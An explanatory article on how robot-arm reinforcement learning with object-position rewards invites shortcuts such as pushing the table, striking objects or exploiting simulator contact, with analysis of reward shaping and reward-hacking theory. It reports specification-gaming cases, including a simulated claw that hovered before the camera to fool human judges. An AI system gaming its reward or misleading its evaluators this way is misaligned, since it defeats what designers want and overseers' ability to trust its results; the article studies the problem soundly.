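# Indirect shortcuts in robot manipulation: moving the table, striking objects and exploiting contact instead of grasping

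## How robot arms are rewarded for moving objects

In robot manipulation, an indirect shortcut is a way of earning a reward for an object's position without using the method the designer intended. For example, a designer who wants an arm to pick up a block and set it down on a marked spot might write a reward that depends on the distance between the block and the spot. The arm might then learn to shove the table until the block gets there. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error against a numerical score. When the task is to move an object, that score often depends mainly on a single distance.

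### One arm, one block, one table

In a simple example, a robot arm on a fixed base has to bring a block on the table in front of it to a target point. Time advances in short steps. At each step, the *state* is a full description of the scene: the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and the position, rotation and speed of the block. The *action* is the command sent to the arm, such as moving the hand two centimetres to the left. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and is now usually a neural network. After the arm moves, the scene is in a new state, and the designer's reward function returns a single number, the *reward*.

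One reward matters little by itself. Training tries to raise the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later ones counting for less. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, define it in the standard way:

R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is set to 0.98, so a reward fifty steps away carries a little over a third of its full weight. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the aim as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards, where "expected" means averaged over chance factors such as the block's starting position.

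Only the reward steers the learning process. Irpan (2018), who had worked on such systems at Google Brain, described a simulated runner that learned to move forward while lying on its back. This looks absurd to people because they already know that running on one's feet works better. The learning program had only lists of numbers for the state and the action, and a positive reward.

### Why simulators invite rewards on object position

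Learning by trial and error takes a great many trials. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, a technical report from OpenAI, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated arm 4.75 million steps to learn to push a box. At the same rate of 25 steps per second, a physical arm would need about 53 hours of continuous motion, plus time for someone to put the box back after every attempt. Some groups train on physical robots, but simulation is faster and avoids damaging equipment.

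A simulator also has to track every body's position to compute how the bodies move. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind both OpenAI papers, holds the position, rotation and velocity of each object at every instant, so a program can compute the distance from block to target in one line of arithmetic. Researchers call such data privileged information because a robot outside the simulator would not have it. *RARM* (2026) describes using it to build rewards as a regular part of training in simulation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also notes that rewards based on measured quantities are easy to compute in simulation, but warns that they don't protect any condition that nobody measures. It gives the example that a program can use recorded poses to compute an object's distance, but judging whether something is clean takes other evidence.

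Measuring the same distance on a physical robot requires estimating where the object is. *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025) describes one pipeline for doing this with a cube: a depth camera photographs the scene, one neural network marks the cube's pixels, and a second combines them with a 3D model of the cube to estimate and track its pose. The estimate is never exact, and small errors matter. When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved a pick-and-place policy from the simulator to a real robot, with a network estimating the box's position from camera images, it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about a centimetre in its observations, it succeeded in all five. Five trials are few, but they illustrate the difference between the exact position available in a simulator and the estimate available on a robot.

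Designers now give the policy imperfect information and reserve exact information for other parts of the system. In *SimToolReal* (2026), which trains robot hands to use tools, the policy works from noisy and delayed observations. The critic, a second network that estimates returns and is used only during training, receives the object's exact pose. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) makes a similar division when judging success. People graded recordings of real robots and humans from 0 to 1 for partial progress, while simulated recordings were graded automatically using task milestones.

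### The two standard formulas

An *object-state reward* is a reward that depends only on the position, orientation or speed of the object, and not on what the robot does to it. With x for the object's position and g for the goal, two forms are standard:

Sparse: r = 0 if ‖x − g‖ < 0.05 m, and r = −1 otherwise

Dense: r = −‖x − g‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. When the block is 20 cm from the target, the sparse reward is −1 and the dense reward is −0.20. At 10 cm, the sparse reward is still −1, but the dense reward rises to −0.10. At 4 cm, the sparse reward is 0. Over a fifty-step attempt without discounting, the sparse rewards total −30 if the block reaches the target after thirty steps and stays there, and −50 if it never arrives. Arriving earlier gives a higher total, however the block is moved.

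A *sparse reward* depends only on whether the goal is met, so it matches the designer's test of success, but an arm that moves at random may never meet the goal and so only ever receive −1. A dense reward is a simple case of *shaping*, extra reward for partial progress that makes a task easier to learn. It guides the learner from the first step, but it can mislead. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several simple rewards based on distance and solved none of their three tasks with them. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, and they suggested that penalties for moving it the wrong way had discouraged contact. A year later, Plappert and colleagues had more success with dense rewards, though sparse ones still worked better with their best algorithm. One reason they gave is that a dense reward biases the policy towards moving the object straight to the goal, even when it would be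 better to grasp it properly first.

Unlike the two formulas above, many current rewards depend partly on how the robot moves the object, as well as on the object's state. *Support2Sim* (2026) compares a reward given only for success at the final step with a dense reward that increases in stages as the robot approaches the object, grasps it, lifts it, carries it over the goal and releases it. *ReDOA* (2026) adds together rewards for the object's progress towards its target state and the hand's closeness to chosen contact points, and subtracts penalties for contacts such as the robot hitting itself.

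### Three tasks with one reward

A clear example is a set of four simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2018. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software for reinforcement learning, now maintains them. The tasks use a model of the Fetch robot, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Each action consists of four numbers, three for moving the hand and one for opening or closing the fingers. An attempt, or *episode*, lasts fifty actions by default, which is two seconds of simulated time. All the tasks except FetchReach involve an object, and these three offer the same choice between the sparse and the dense formula, with the same tolerance of 5 cm.

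| Task | Gripper | Target | Intended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FetchPush | locked shut | on the table | push the box |
| FetchSlide | locked shut | on a long slippery table, out of the arm's reach | strike the puck so that it slides and stops at the target |
| FetchPickAndPlace | free to open and close | on the table or up to 0.45 m above it | grasp the box and carry it |

The *intended method* is the way the designer had in mind of reaching the goal, whether or not the reward includes it. FetchPush, FetchSlide and FetchPickAndPlace all use the same reward function, which does not include the intended method. The designers steered the method through the setup of each task instead. In FetchPush they locked the fingers to prevent grasping, but Plappert and colleagues report that the learned behaviour was still usually a mixture of pushing and rolling. For FetchSlide, the Farama Foundation's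 *Slide* documentation describes a table with low friction and a target outside the robot's workspace, which leaves the arm little choice except to hit the puck. In FetchPickAndPlace some targets are in the air, where the arm cannot deliver the box by pushing it along the table, but pushing can still work for the targets on the table.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Push* documentation, the policy receives 25 numbers, including the block's exact coordinates, rotation and velocity, and the gripper's position. None of them describes the table. The designers evidently assumed the table was a fixed part of the scene.

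Several of the documented cases use *hindsight experience replay*, without which learning from the sparse formula would hardly be practical on these tasks. The policy takes the target as an input, alongside the state. Suppose the arm aims a puck at one point and the puck stops at another. The reward was −1 throughout, and an ordinary algorithm learns next to nothing from it. Hindsight experience replay stores the attempt twice, first as it happened and then with the goal replaced by a position the puck did reach and the rewards recomputed to match, so that the second copy contains a success. OpenAI likened this to pretending that the outcome had been the goal. From many such copies the policy gradually learns which actions send the puck where, until it can hit the intended targets. In the 2017 experiments the underlying algorithm solved none of the three tasks alone, but with the technique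 added it solved all three almost perfectly. The technique needs a reward that software can recompute for a goal chosen afterwards, and a reward based on the distance between two points is very easy to recompute. Because the goal can be replaced in this way, any movement of the object, whatever its cause, can enter the training data as a success at reaching some position.

### Indirect shortcuts and specification gaming

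An *indirect shortcut* is a way of earning an object-state reward without using the intended method. The documented cases fall into three kinds.

An arm can move whatever supports the object or carries the target. If the block rests on a movable table, pushing the table moves the block. If the target is a mark on something movable, bringing the mark to the block reduces the distance between them just as well as moving the block would.

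An arm can also strike, throw or drag the object itself when the designer intended the arm to grasp and carry it. Whether such a motion is a shortcut depends on the task. Hitting a puck sharply is the intended behavior in FetchSlide but would be a shortcut in a task meant to teach grasping.

The remaining kind of shortcut exploits errors in how simulators approximate contact between solid bodies. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on grasping with robot hands, reports that policies frequently do this, typically by relying on unrealistic friction, and then fail on the physical robot. Pushing a table or hitting a block, by contrast, could work on a physical robot, though not in a way anyone wanted.

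All three shortcuts are closely related to specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 examples of specification gaming and other unexpected results, describe one outside robotics, in a boat-racing game whose score included points for hitting targets along the course. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. They conclude that a reward function can't be judged by itself, since the same scoring on a course without a lagoon would probably have produced different behaviour. For a robot arm, whether the table can slide may matter as much as the reward function.

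Some robots game their reward in ways that fall outside the definition of an indirect shortcut. Dharna and colleagues also describe a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between it and the camera, so that the people judging the video thought it had grasped the object. The reward came from human judgement, and the object did not have to move.

Not every odd result is gaming. Irpan considered reward hacking, a common name for much the same thing, the exception. In his experience, training far more often gets stuck on a mediocre habit. The arm that learned to leave the box alone is an example, since it earned a poor reward. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an early list of cases, reserves the term "specification gaming" for clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal. An indirect shortcut does earn the reward, but it may still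 not be gaming. Suppose an arm drags a block to its target when the designer expected a grasp. Whether this counts as gaming depends on if the designer wanted anything more than for the block to get there.

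## Why a reward on object position cannot tell a grasp from a push

An arm that drags a block to its target, when the designer expected a grasp, may be earning the highest return available. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The reward depends on the state only through the object's pose, meaning its position and orientation.
2. Two policies that move the object in the same way therefore earn the same return.
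3. When two policies move the object differently, the one that brings it to the goal sooner and more reliably earns more.
4. Pushing is often faster and more reliable than grasping, and easier to find by random exploration.

If all four claims hold, training will tend to produce a push wherever a push can reach the goal. The last claim is the weakest. It is about particular robots and objects, and it is sometimes false.

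### Equal motion of the object, equal return

A reward's formula shows whether it depends only on the object. *Maximum Entropy-Regularized Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which uses OpenAI's simulated robot tasks, divides the state into the object's pose and a "context state" that holds the rest, such as the gripper's position. The three Fetch tasks share a reward that uses nothing from the context state. Staged rewards that also give credit for grasping or lifting do use it, so the argument as it stands doesn't apply to them.

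Write x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on for the object's pose after each step, and ρ(x) for the reward that a pose earns with the target fixed. The return of one attempt is then

R = ρ(x₁) + γ·ρ(x₂) + γ²·ρ(x₃) + …

The return adds up rewards that depend only on the block's pose, not on the arm, the fingers or the table. A push and a grasp that take the block through the same poses at the same times therefore earn the same return. If the motion is partly random, two policies have the same expected return when they give the block the same probability of being in each pose at every step.

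Even that condition is stricter than necessary. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write a policy's expected return as the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the policy's discounted visit count, which is the expected number of visits with later ones counting for less. If the reward depends only on the object's pose, the counts for visits that share a pose can be added together. Two policies then earn the same return whenever the object spends the same discounted time in each pose, in whatever order. Under the sparse reward, all that matters is when the object is within 5 cm of the target. An arm that carries a block in an arc and one that shoves it in a zigzag earn the same return if the block comes within that distance at the same step and stays there.

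In practice a push and a grasp rarely move a block identically, because a grasp usually lifts it. When the target is on the table, the dense reward penalizes that lift. If the block lies 20 cm from the target, raising it 10 cm straight up increases the distance to 22.4 cm, so the reward falls from −0.20 to −0.224. This fits the bias towards the direct route that Plappert and colleagues described.

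### A grasp and a push compared

In this invented example, an attempt lasts 50 steps, and the reward is −1 for each step until the block reaches the goal. Rewards are not discounted, so a failed attempt totals −50.

| Policy | Arrival, if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | step 30 | 0.6 | −38 |
| Push | step 15 | 0.9 | −18.5 |
| Grasp that never fails | step 30 | 1.0 | −30 |

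The first two returns come from weighting each outcome by its probability:

Grasp: 0.6 × (−30) + 0.4 × (−50) = −38

Push: 0.9 × (−15) + 0.1 × (−50) = −18.5

Practice can make the grasp more reliable, but even a perfect grasp returns −30, which is 11.5 less than the push, so a penalty on pushing would have to exceed 11.5 to reverse the order. With OpenAI's discount factor of 0.98, the three returns become −26.4, −14.9 and −22.7, and the ranking is the same.

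The example also shows that a faster policy can score higher despite being less reliable. A push that arrived at step 15 but worked only 60% of the time would return −29 on average, slightly better than the grasp that never fails. Someone counting successes would choose the grasp. The penalty per step determines how much failure a faster success can offset, and a designer who chose −1 for convenience may never have considered that tradeoff.

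If the reward instead depends only on whether the block is at the goal at the last step, speed doesn't matter. The perfect grasp then beats the push, although the 60% grasp still loses to it. One of the shaped rewards that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried has a similar effect. It gives a reward at each step for the reduction in distance since the step before. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so only the block's final position matters. The usual sparse reward also depends on how long the object stays at the goal, so a puck that slides across the target and off the other side earns the better reward only while it is within the tolerance. All of these formulas depend on the object's motion, and none contains a term for how the robot moved it.

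### Is pushing really easier?

The best evidence that random exploration finds pushes more easily than grasps comes from OpenAI's 2017 experiments. In the pick-and-place task, Andrychowicz and colleagues put every target between 10 and 45 cm above the table to force the robot to grasp rather than push. They could not train any policy this way, so they recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box and began half of all attempts from it. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task with targets in the air but without starting any attempts from a grasp, and hindsight experience replay always failed. The pushing task, with the same robot and the same kind of reward, needed no special starting state.

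Lifting is harder to learn than pushing, probably because more things have to go right. A hand moving at random pushes a block whenever the two collide. To lift the block, the hand has to come down around it with the fingers open, close them, and keep them closed while rising. Hindsight experience replay probably makes the difference larger, because the arm can learn from every accidental push but not from a lift that never happens.

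Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the head start was unnecessary if some targets were on the table and others in the air, and Plappert and colleagues built FetchPickAndPlace that way. Perhaps the robot learns to approach and move the box by practicing with the targets on the table, and then occasionally lifts it, which gives it a chance to learn from the lifts. The same algorithm can therefore learn to grasp, although a grasp is harder to find than a push.

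The experiments compare two different tasks, one with locked fingers and one with free fingers, and don't compare a push with a grasp on the same target. So they support the claim about exploration much better than the claim that a practised push is faster or more reliable.

That second claim fails in several common situations. A push along the table can't raise a block to a target in the air or get it over the wall of a box. A heavy object on a rough surface may tip instead of sliding, and a ball may roll away. Tight tolerances also favour a grasp, because a held block moves with the gripper, while the robot can no longer correct the path of a block that has left its hand. OpenAI's sliding task gives some idea of the difficulty. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a slide as successful if the puck ended within 20 cm of the target, against 7 cm for pushing and pick-and-place. Even so, only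 one of their four ways of choosing replacement goals solved sliding almost perfectly, while three of the four solved both other tasks. This comparison makes grasping look slightly easier than it was, because pick-and-place had the head start.

Where pushing fails, an object-state reward can produce a grasp even though it has no term for grasping. In intermediate cases, a grasp would be best but the arm may not learn it. Suppose the push in the invented example were slower and arrived at step 35, still with a success rate of 0.9. Its average return would be −36.5. A perfect grasp would do better, at −30, but a grasp that works 60% of the time would do worse, at −38. Grasps would have to succeed more than 67.5% of the time to beat the push, and an arm that learned to push first might never practise grasping enough to reach that rate.

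### Why shaping can't rescue a losing grasp

Rewarding the arm for partial progress towards a grasp is an obvious remedy that can create new shortcuts. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

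Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem more promising. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. Without discounting, moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back incurs an equal penalty. The bicycle would therefore have gained reward on one half of each circle and lost the same amount on the other half.

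The proof that this leaves the best policies unchanged is short. At step t the discounted extra reward is γᵗ⁺¹·Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗ·Φ(sₜ). When these terms are added up over an attempt, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, what remains after T steps is

new return = old return + γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The policy does not affect the starting state s₀, so the last term is the same for every policy. If an attempt never ends, the middle term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If attempts end, the designer removes the middle term by setting the potential to zero at the end. The return of every policy from a given start then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

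Suppose the arm's potential is 10 while the gripper holds the block and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Closing the fingers on the block adds 10 to the reward, and letting go subtracts 10. If the arm still holds the block when the attempt ends, the potential drops to 0, which subtracts the 10. The grasp in the first invented example therefore still returns −38 and the push −18.5. A potential of 1,000 would give the same returns.

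The condition at the end matters because robot training usually cuts attempts off after a fixed time. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the guarantee can fail when attempts stop in states with different potentials. Suppose the designer gives a held block a potential of 20 and forgets to reset it. An arm that always grasps successfully and is still holding the block at the end now gets a return of −10, which beats the push. The designer might be pleased, but the extra reward now rewards the arm for holding the block at the end.

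Shaping can still change what an arm learns during training. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of future return already include the potentials. Shaping might therefore help the arm get past the stage where its grasps fail too often to outscore the slower push. No grasp can outscore the faster push, however, so a learner that reached the optimum would still push.

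The same limit applies to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses a vision language model to supply the potentials. Shaping preserves the order of policies even when the potentials are wrong, provided they are zero at the end of the episode. The model's mistakes therefore cannot change which policy is best, but if a shortcut already earns the most reward, shaping will not change that either.

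To make a grasp earn more than a push, a designer needs an extra reward outside this family. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged. Here the designer wants the optimal policy to change, but it may not change as intended. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards generated by language models, warns that a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which attempts earn the most, and that a bonus at every step can favour drawn-out attempts. An arm with a one-time bonus for grasping might pinch the block briefly, let go and then push it.

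### Tasks that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked more generally whether there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A designer could describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of states and actions. A preference for grasping over pushing fits naturally into the ranking of trajectories, which they included to cover how an agent satisfies a goal. For each description, they proved that some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward.

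One of their examples requires an agent to use each of two actions in exactly one of two states. A robot version might have an arm deliver two blocks, one after the other. The designer wants it to push one and grasp the other, in either order, and the state keeps no record of how the first block travelled. Let p₁ and g₁ be the total rewards for pushing and grasping the first block, and p₂ and g₂ those for the second. Then

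(p₁ + g₂) + (g₁ + p₂) = (p₁ + p₂) + (g₁ + g₂)

The two acceptable plans on the left have the same combined return as the two unacceptable plans on the right, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are.

Such cases also arise when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also gave an algorithm that efficiently decides, for any finite environment, whether a suitable reward exists and constructs one if it does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that they did not provide general conditions that separate the expressible tasks from the rest.

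The theorem explains little about the case of a single block. It concerns rewards that can use the whole state and still fail, whereas a reward on object state fails because it omits most of the state. Carrying a block to a target is probably easy to express as a reward. Skalse and colleagues show that any policy is optimal under a reward that gives 0 when the agent takes an action the policy would take and −1 otherwise. This includes a competent grasping policy, although writing the reward this way requires already having the policy.

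The theorem matters more when the designer wants the reward to depend on the past. A block resting on its target looks the same whether the arm carried it or pushed it there. If the designer wants to reward, at the end, only blocks that left the table on the way, the state has to include a record of the lift. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes a general way to do this, which attaches to each state a formula that tracks the relevant history, so that a reward on the enlarged state is Markov again. For the block, a single yes-or-no variable recording whether it has left the table would be enough.

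Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who writes a reward for a table bolted to the floor therefore can't assume that it expresses the same task when the table can slide. Their analysis doesn't consider how an agent learns, so it doesn't predict which method a robot arm will find first.

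### When two rewards disagree

Skalse and colleagues compare the reward used in training, the *proxy*, with the *true reward*, which expresses what the designer wants. They call the pair *hackable* if the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. The pair in the first invented example is hackable if the designer values only blocks that arrive in the gripper. The true reward is then 0.6 for the grasp and 0 for the push, while the proxy gives −38 for the grasp and −18.5 for the push.

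Their main theorem extends this to nearly every pair of rewards. If an agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The reasoning is simplest for agents that can also choose at random between two policies at the start of an attempt. Suppose two rewards never disagree. Any policy ties with some mixture of the best and worst policies under the first reward, and with some mixture of them under the second. If those mixtures differed, one halfway between them would beat the policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, so the rewards would disagree. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for each policy, which means the rewards rank all policies identically.

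The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that earn close to the maximum proxy reward, but there can be exceptions when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean three rooms of equal value. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans, even though this ignores the kitchen. Rewarding it for the attic alone does, because cleaning only the attic then ranks above cleaning both other rooms. So leaving something out of a reward can be harmless when the options are limited, as when an arm has only one workable way to deliver a block.

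The theorem is a weaker warning for robot arms than it first appears, because it assumes a finite number of states, while an arm moves continuously. It also counts every disagreement between the reward and the designer's ranking of policies, however slight, even over policies that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem does show that adding a term for finger contact won't remove every disagreement unless the new reward ranks policies exactly as the designer would. Whether the remaining disagreements matter depends on which policies the arm learns.

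*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what happens in training. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate, and hacking occurs when training on the proxy lowers the true reward below what the base policy earned. If the base policy is the 60% grasp, every block that reaches the target is in the gripper, so a reward for arriving and a reward for arriving in the gripper give the same score. Training on position then produces the push. If the designer wanted the blocks carried, the true reward falls from 0.6 to 0 and the push is hacking. If the designer only wanted blocks at the target, the true reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the push is an improvement.

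### Rewards that include the gripper

A designer doesn't have to reward only the object's pose. A simulator computes contacts between bodies anyway, so a reward could require both fingers to be touching the block. The standard definition of a reward function allows it to depend on the entire state and the action. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose the object's position as the goal, although their framework allows a goal to specify any property of the state, up to the complete state. The inability to separate a grasp from a push therefore comes from the variables that a designer puts into the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

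Adding a variable to the reward helps only if the variable differs between grasping and pushing. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried a term that encouraged the gripper to move towards the object. This term depends on the arm, but both methods begin with reaching for the block. The variable must also affect how the reward ranks the two methods. A potential of 10 for holding the block depends on the gripper at every step but leaves the push exactly as far ahead as before.

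Even a well-chosen contact variable covers only part of what people mean by picking something up. An arm can close both fingers on a block and drag it along the table without lifting it. It can also hold the block correctly while pushing the table out of place, and a reward that depends only on the block and the fingers will not penalize this.

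## Moving the table or the target instead of the object

In OpenAI's FetchPush task, an arm reportedly earned its reward by pushing the table instead of the block. In a similar story, the target was part of the table, and an arm brought the target closer by knocking the table over.

Both cases depend on the *reference frame*, which is what a position is measured against. A cup on a moving train keeps its position relative to the train while its position relative to the station changes. For a robot arm, the two frames that matter here are the *world frame*, fixed to the room, and the *table frame*, fixed to the table. As long as the table stays still, positions in the two frames differ only by a constant, so a designer can mix the frames up without noticing.

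### How a shift of the table earns the reward

Let T be the table's position in the room and u the block's position on the table. If the table slides without turning, the block's position in the room is

x = T + u

With the target g fixed in the room, the distance in the reward becomes

‖g − x‖ = ‖g − T − u‖

The arm can shorten this distance by pushing the block, which changes u, or by pushing the table, which changes T. Suppose the block starts 15 cm from the target and the arm pushes the table 12 cm, carrying the block straight towards the target. The block is now 3 cm from the target, although it has not moved relative to the table. FetchPush has a tolerance of 5 cm, so this counts as a success. The sparse reward rises from −1 to 0, and the dense reward from −0.15 to −0.03.

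The shove doesn't have to be precise. A slide of between 10 and 20 cm in the right direction would work, and a 12 cm slide could be about 17 degrees off course and still work. The block is also unlikely to slip. If the coefficient of friction between block and table is 0.5, the block slips only when the table accelerates at more than 4.9 m/s². Moving the table 12 cm in one second, speeding up for half that time and slowing down for the rest, takes only 0.48 m/s².

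The distances in FetchPush are short enough for sliding the table to work. According to the Farama Foundation, the block and the target both start within 15 cm of the gripper's starting point along each horizontal axis, so they are at most 42 cm apart. The target is fixed at the height of a block resting on the table, so the table would have to slide without tipping to keep the block at that height.

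### The arm that moved the FetchPush table

FetchPush measures the block's position in global coordinates (the world frame), according to its documentation, and Galilai Group's *Gymnasium Robotics* describes the target as a stationary coordinate. So if the table can slide, the robot can be rewarded for sliding it to bring the block to the target.

There is little evidence that a trained arm has moved the table to reach its goal. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list that Krakovna maintains, says in one sentence that an arm trained with hindsight experience replay to slide a block to a target on a table reached the goal by moving the table. The entry attributes the case to Chopra (2018), credits Matthew Rahtz for the example, and cites as its source a GitHub issue (a public report on a software project's website) about FetchPush-v0. The list links to videos for many other cases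 but not for this one, and the entry doesn't mention how often the arm succeeded this way or whether the table slid or tipped.

It is also unclear why the table could move. In MuJoCo, a body can move only if its model includes a joint, such as a hinge or a sliding joint. In *body_interaction.py*, a short example program, the model contains a cylinder, a box and a ball that acts as the robot. The cylinder has two sliding joints, so the ball can push it around the floor, but the box has no joints and stays in place when the ball hits it. If the table in Chopra's simulation moved as a solid body, its model must have had a joint, but the list doesn't show whether OpenAI had included one or Chopra had changed the model. The Farama Foundation's version history doesn't settle this, because it begins at v1 and records changes only to the underlying software and the way attempts start.

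The arithmetic shows that FetchPush would reward moving a loose table, but the claim that an arm learned to do so rests on a one-sentence summary of a bug report. The summary is believable because the ordinary training method could easily produce this behavior. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* released code for hindsight experience replay alongside the new tasks, so Chopra was using a standard combination. An arm that moves at random will sometimes bump the edge of a loose table and shift the block. Hindsight experience replay would then treat the accident as a success, and the arm could learn from it.

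The design of FetchPush would not have discouraged moving the table. Plappert and colleagues locked the gripper, which can still push a table as easily as a block. The policy also receives the block's position and velocity relative to the gripper. While the gripper pushes the table steadily, the block stays the same distance from the gripper and has no velocity relative to it, as it would if the gripper were holding it. The block may even be easier to steer when the table carries it, since it doesn't roll as it often does when the gripper pushes it directly.

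### The target that came to the arm

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a simulated arm that a friend of Irpan's was training to reach for a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, and the table wasn't anchored. The arm learned to hit the table hard enough to knock it over, which moved the target next to the end of the arm.

This was a reaching task with no object to deliver, so strictly it did not involve an object-state reward. The arithmetic is nearly the same, however. Let h be the position of the hand and v the target's position relative to the table. As long as the table doesn't turn, the distance is

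‖T + v − h‖

The designer expected the arm to change h, but changing T works too. Knocking the table over rotates it, which can move the target much further than sliding the table would. Suppose the target starts 1 m above the floor and 40 cm behind the edge over which the table tips. Once the table is on its side, the target is 40 cm above the floor and 1 m in front of that edge, about 1.5 m from where it started.

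Irpan writes that the target "just so happened" to land in the right place, which suggests that the first success was an accident. In a simulator where every attempt starts from the same state, the same slam makes the table fall the same way, so training can reinforce it. Varying the starting positions of the table and arm would probably make the slam less reliable, but a simple shove could still bring the target closer.

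A target that moves with the table can also produce a shortcut when the task is to deliver a block, but only if the block stays behind. Suppose the block stands on a separate stand, 15 cm from a mark on the table. Sliding the table 12 cm towards the stand brings the mark within 3 cm of the block, and a reward based on their distance counts this as a success. If the block is on the same table as the mark, both move together:

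(T + v) − (T + u) = v − u

The table's position cancels, and sliding it gently gains nothing.

Irpan's post tells this story and two others, including one about a robot hand and a hammer. He warned that all three were secondhand and that he had seen no videos, but he found them plausible because his own experiments had gone wrong so often. He doesn't name the friend or the simulator, so nobody can check the story against the original code.

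The two table stories are probably separate incidents. Irpan published his post on 14 February 2018, and The Register's *Wanna build an AI robot?* (2018) reported the release of OpenAI's robotics tasks on 26 February, so Irpan's friend probably wasn't using FetchPush. The tasks in the two stories also differ. Two weakly documented reports of different mistakes are somewhat better evidence than one report that two people retold, but they don't show how common the problem is.

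### Anchoring the table

The simplest repair is to anchor the table, which in MuJoCo means leaving out its joints. T then stays constant, so the robot can bring the block closer to a fixed target only by changing the block's position on the table. Anchoring also removes the shortcut in Irpan's story, because a target attached to the table can no longer move.

Unlike a penalty, anchoring has no weight to tune, and the arm can't move the table slightly to deliver the block faster. But it protects only the bodies that the designer thought to anchor. If the block sits on an unanchored tray on the table, the arm can push the tray. A designer can't anchor everything, since the task requires some objects to move.

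Newer benchmarks also guard against moving the target. In DexSuite's push task, the goal is a fixed sphere that other bodies pass through, so the arm can't knock it towards the cube. The cube also has to stay on the table, but a cube riding on a sliding table would meet that condition. One task in ManiSkill's *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks* is to pick up an object and move it to a goal. The robot succeeds if the object is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the robot is nearly still. A robot resting against a table it has just shoved could satisfy both conditions. Neither test checks whether the table has moved, which is adequate as long as the simulated table can't move.

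### Measuring from the table

If the table has to be movable, the designer can measure both the block and the target from it. The effect of a gentle slide then depends on where the block rests and what the target is attached to:

| Block rests on | Target is attached to | Effect of sliding the table gently |
|---|---|---|
| the table | the room | carries the block to or from the target |
| a separate stand | the table | carries the target to or from the block |
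| the table | the table | none |
| a separate stand | the room | none |

Even when the reward depends on the block's position relative to the table, an arm can earn it by moving the table in certain ways. If the arm jerks the table fast enough, the block stays behind, as a plate does when someone pulls the cloth from under it. If the table jumps 12 cm to the left and the block stays where it was in the room, the block has moved 12 cm to the right relative to the table. Tilting the table can also make the block slide to the mark. Both methods are harder to control than a steady shove.

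The right reference frame depends on the task's purpose. Someone laying a table wants the plate in front of a chair, and probably wants it to keep its place on the table if the table moves. Someone who needs a part directly under a fixed camera cares about its position in the room. Sliding the table then puts the part where it should be, so the designer must be objecting to something else, such as the disturbance to everything else on the table.

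With hindsight experience replay, the software also has to record the block's position in the same frame as the goal. If the original reward uses the table frame but the replayed copies use world coordinates, an attempt that only moved the table earns nothing at first, but then enters the training data as a success at reaching the block's new position in the room. The documentation for UniROS, a framework for training robots, specifies that the cube's position and the goal share a coordinate frame in its push task.

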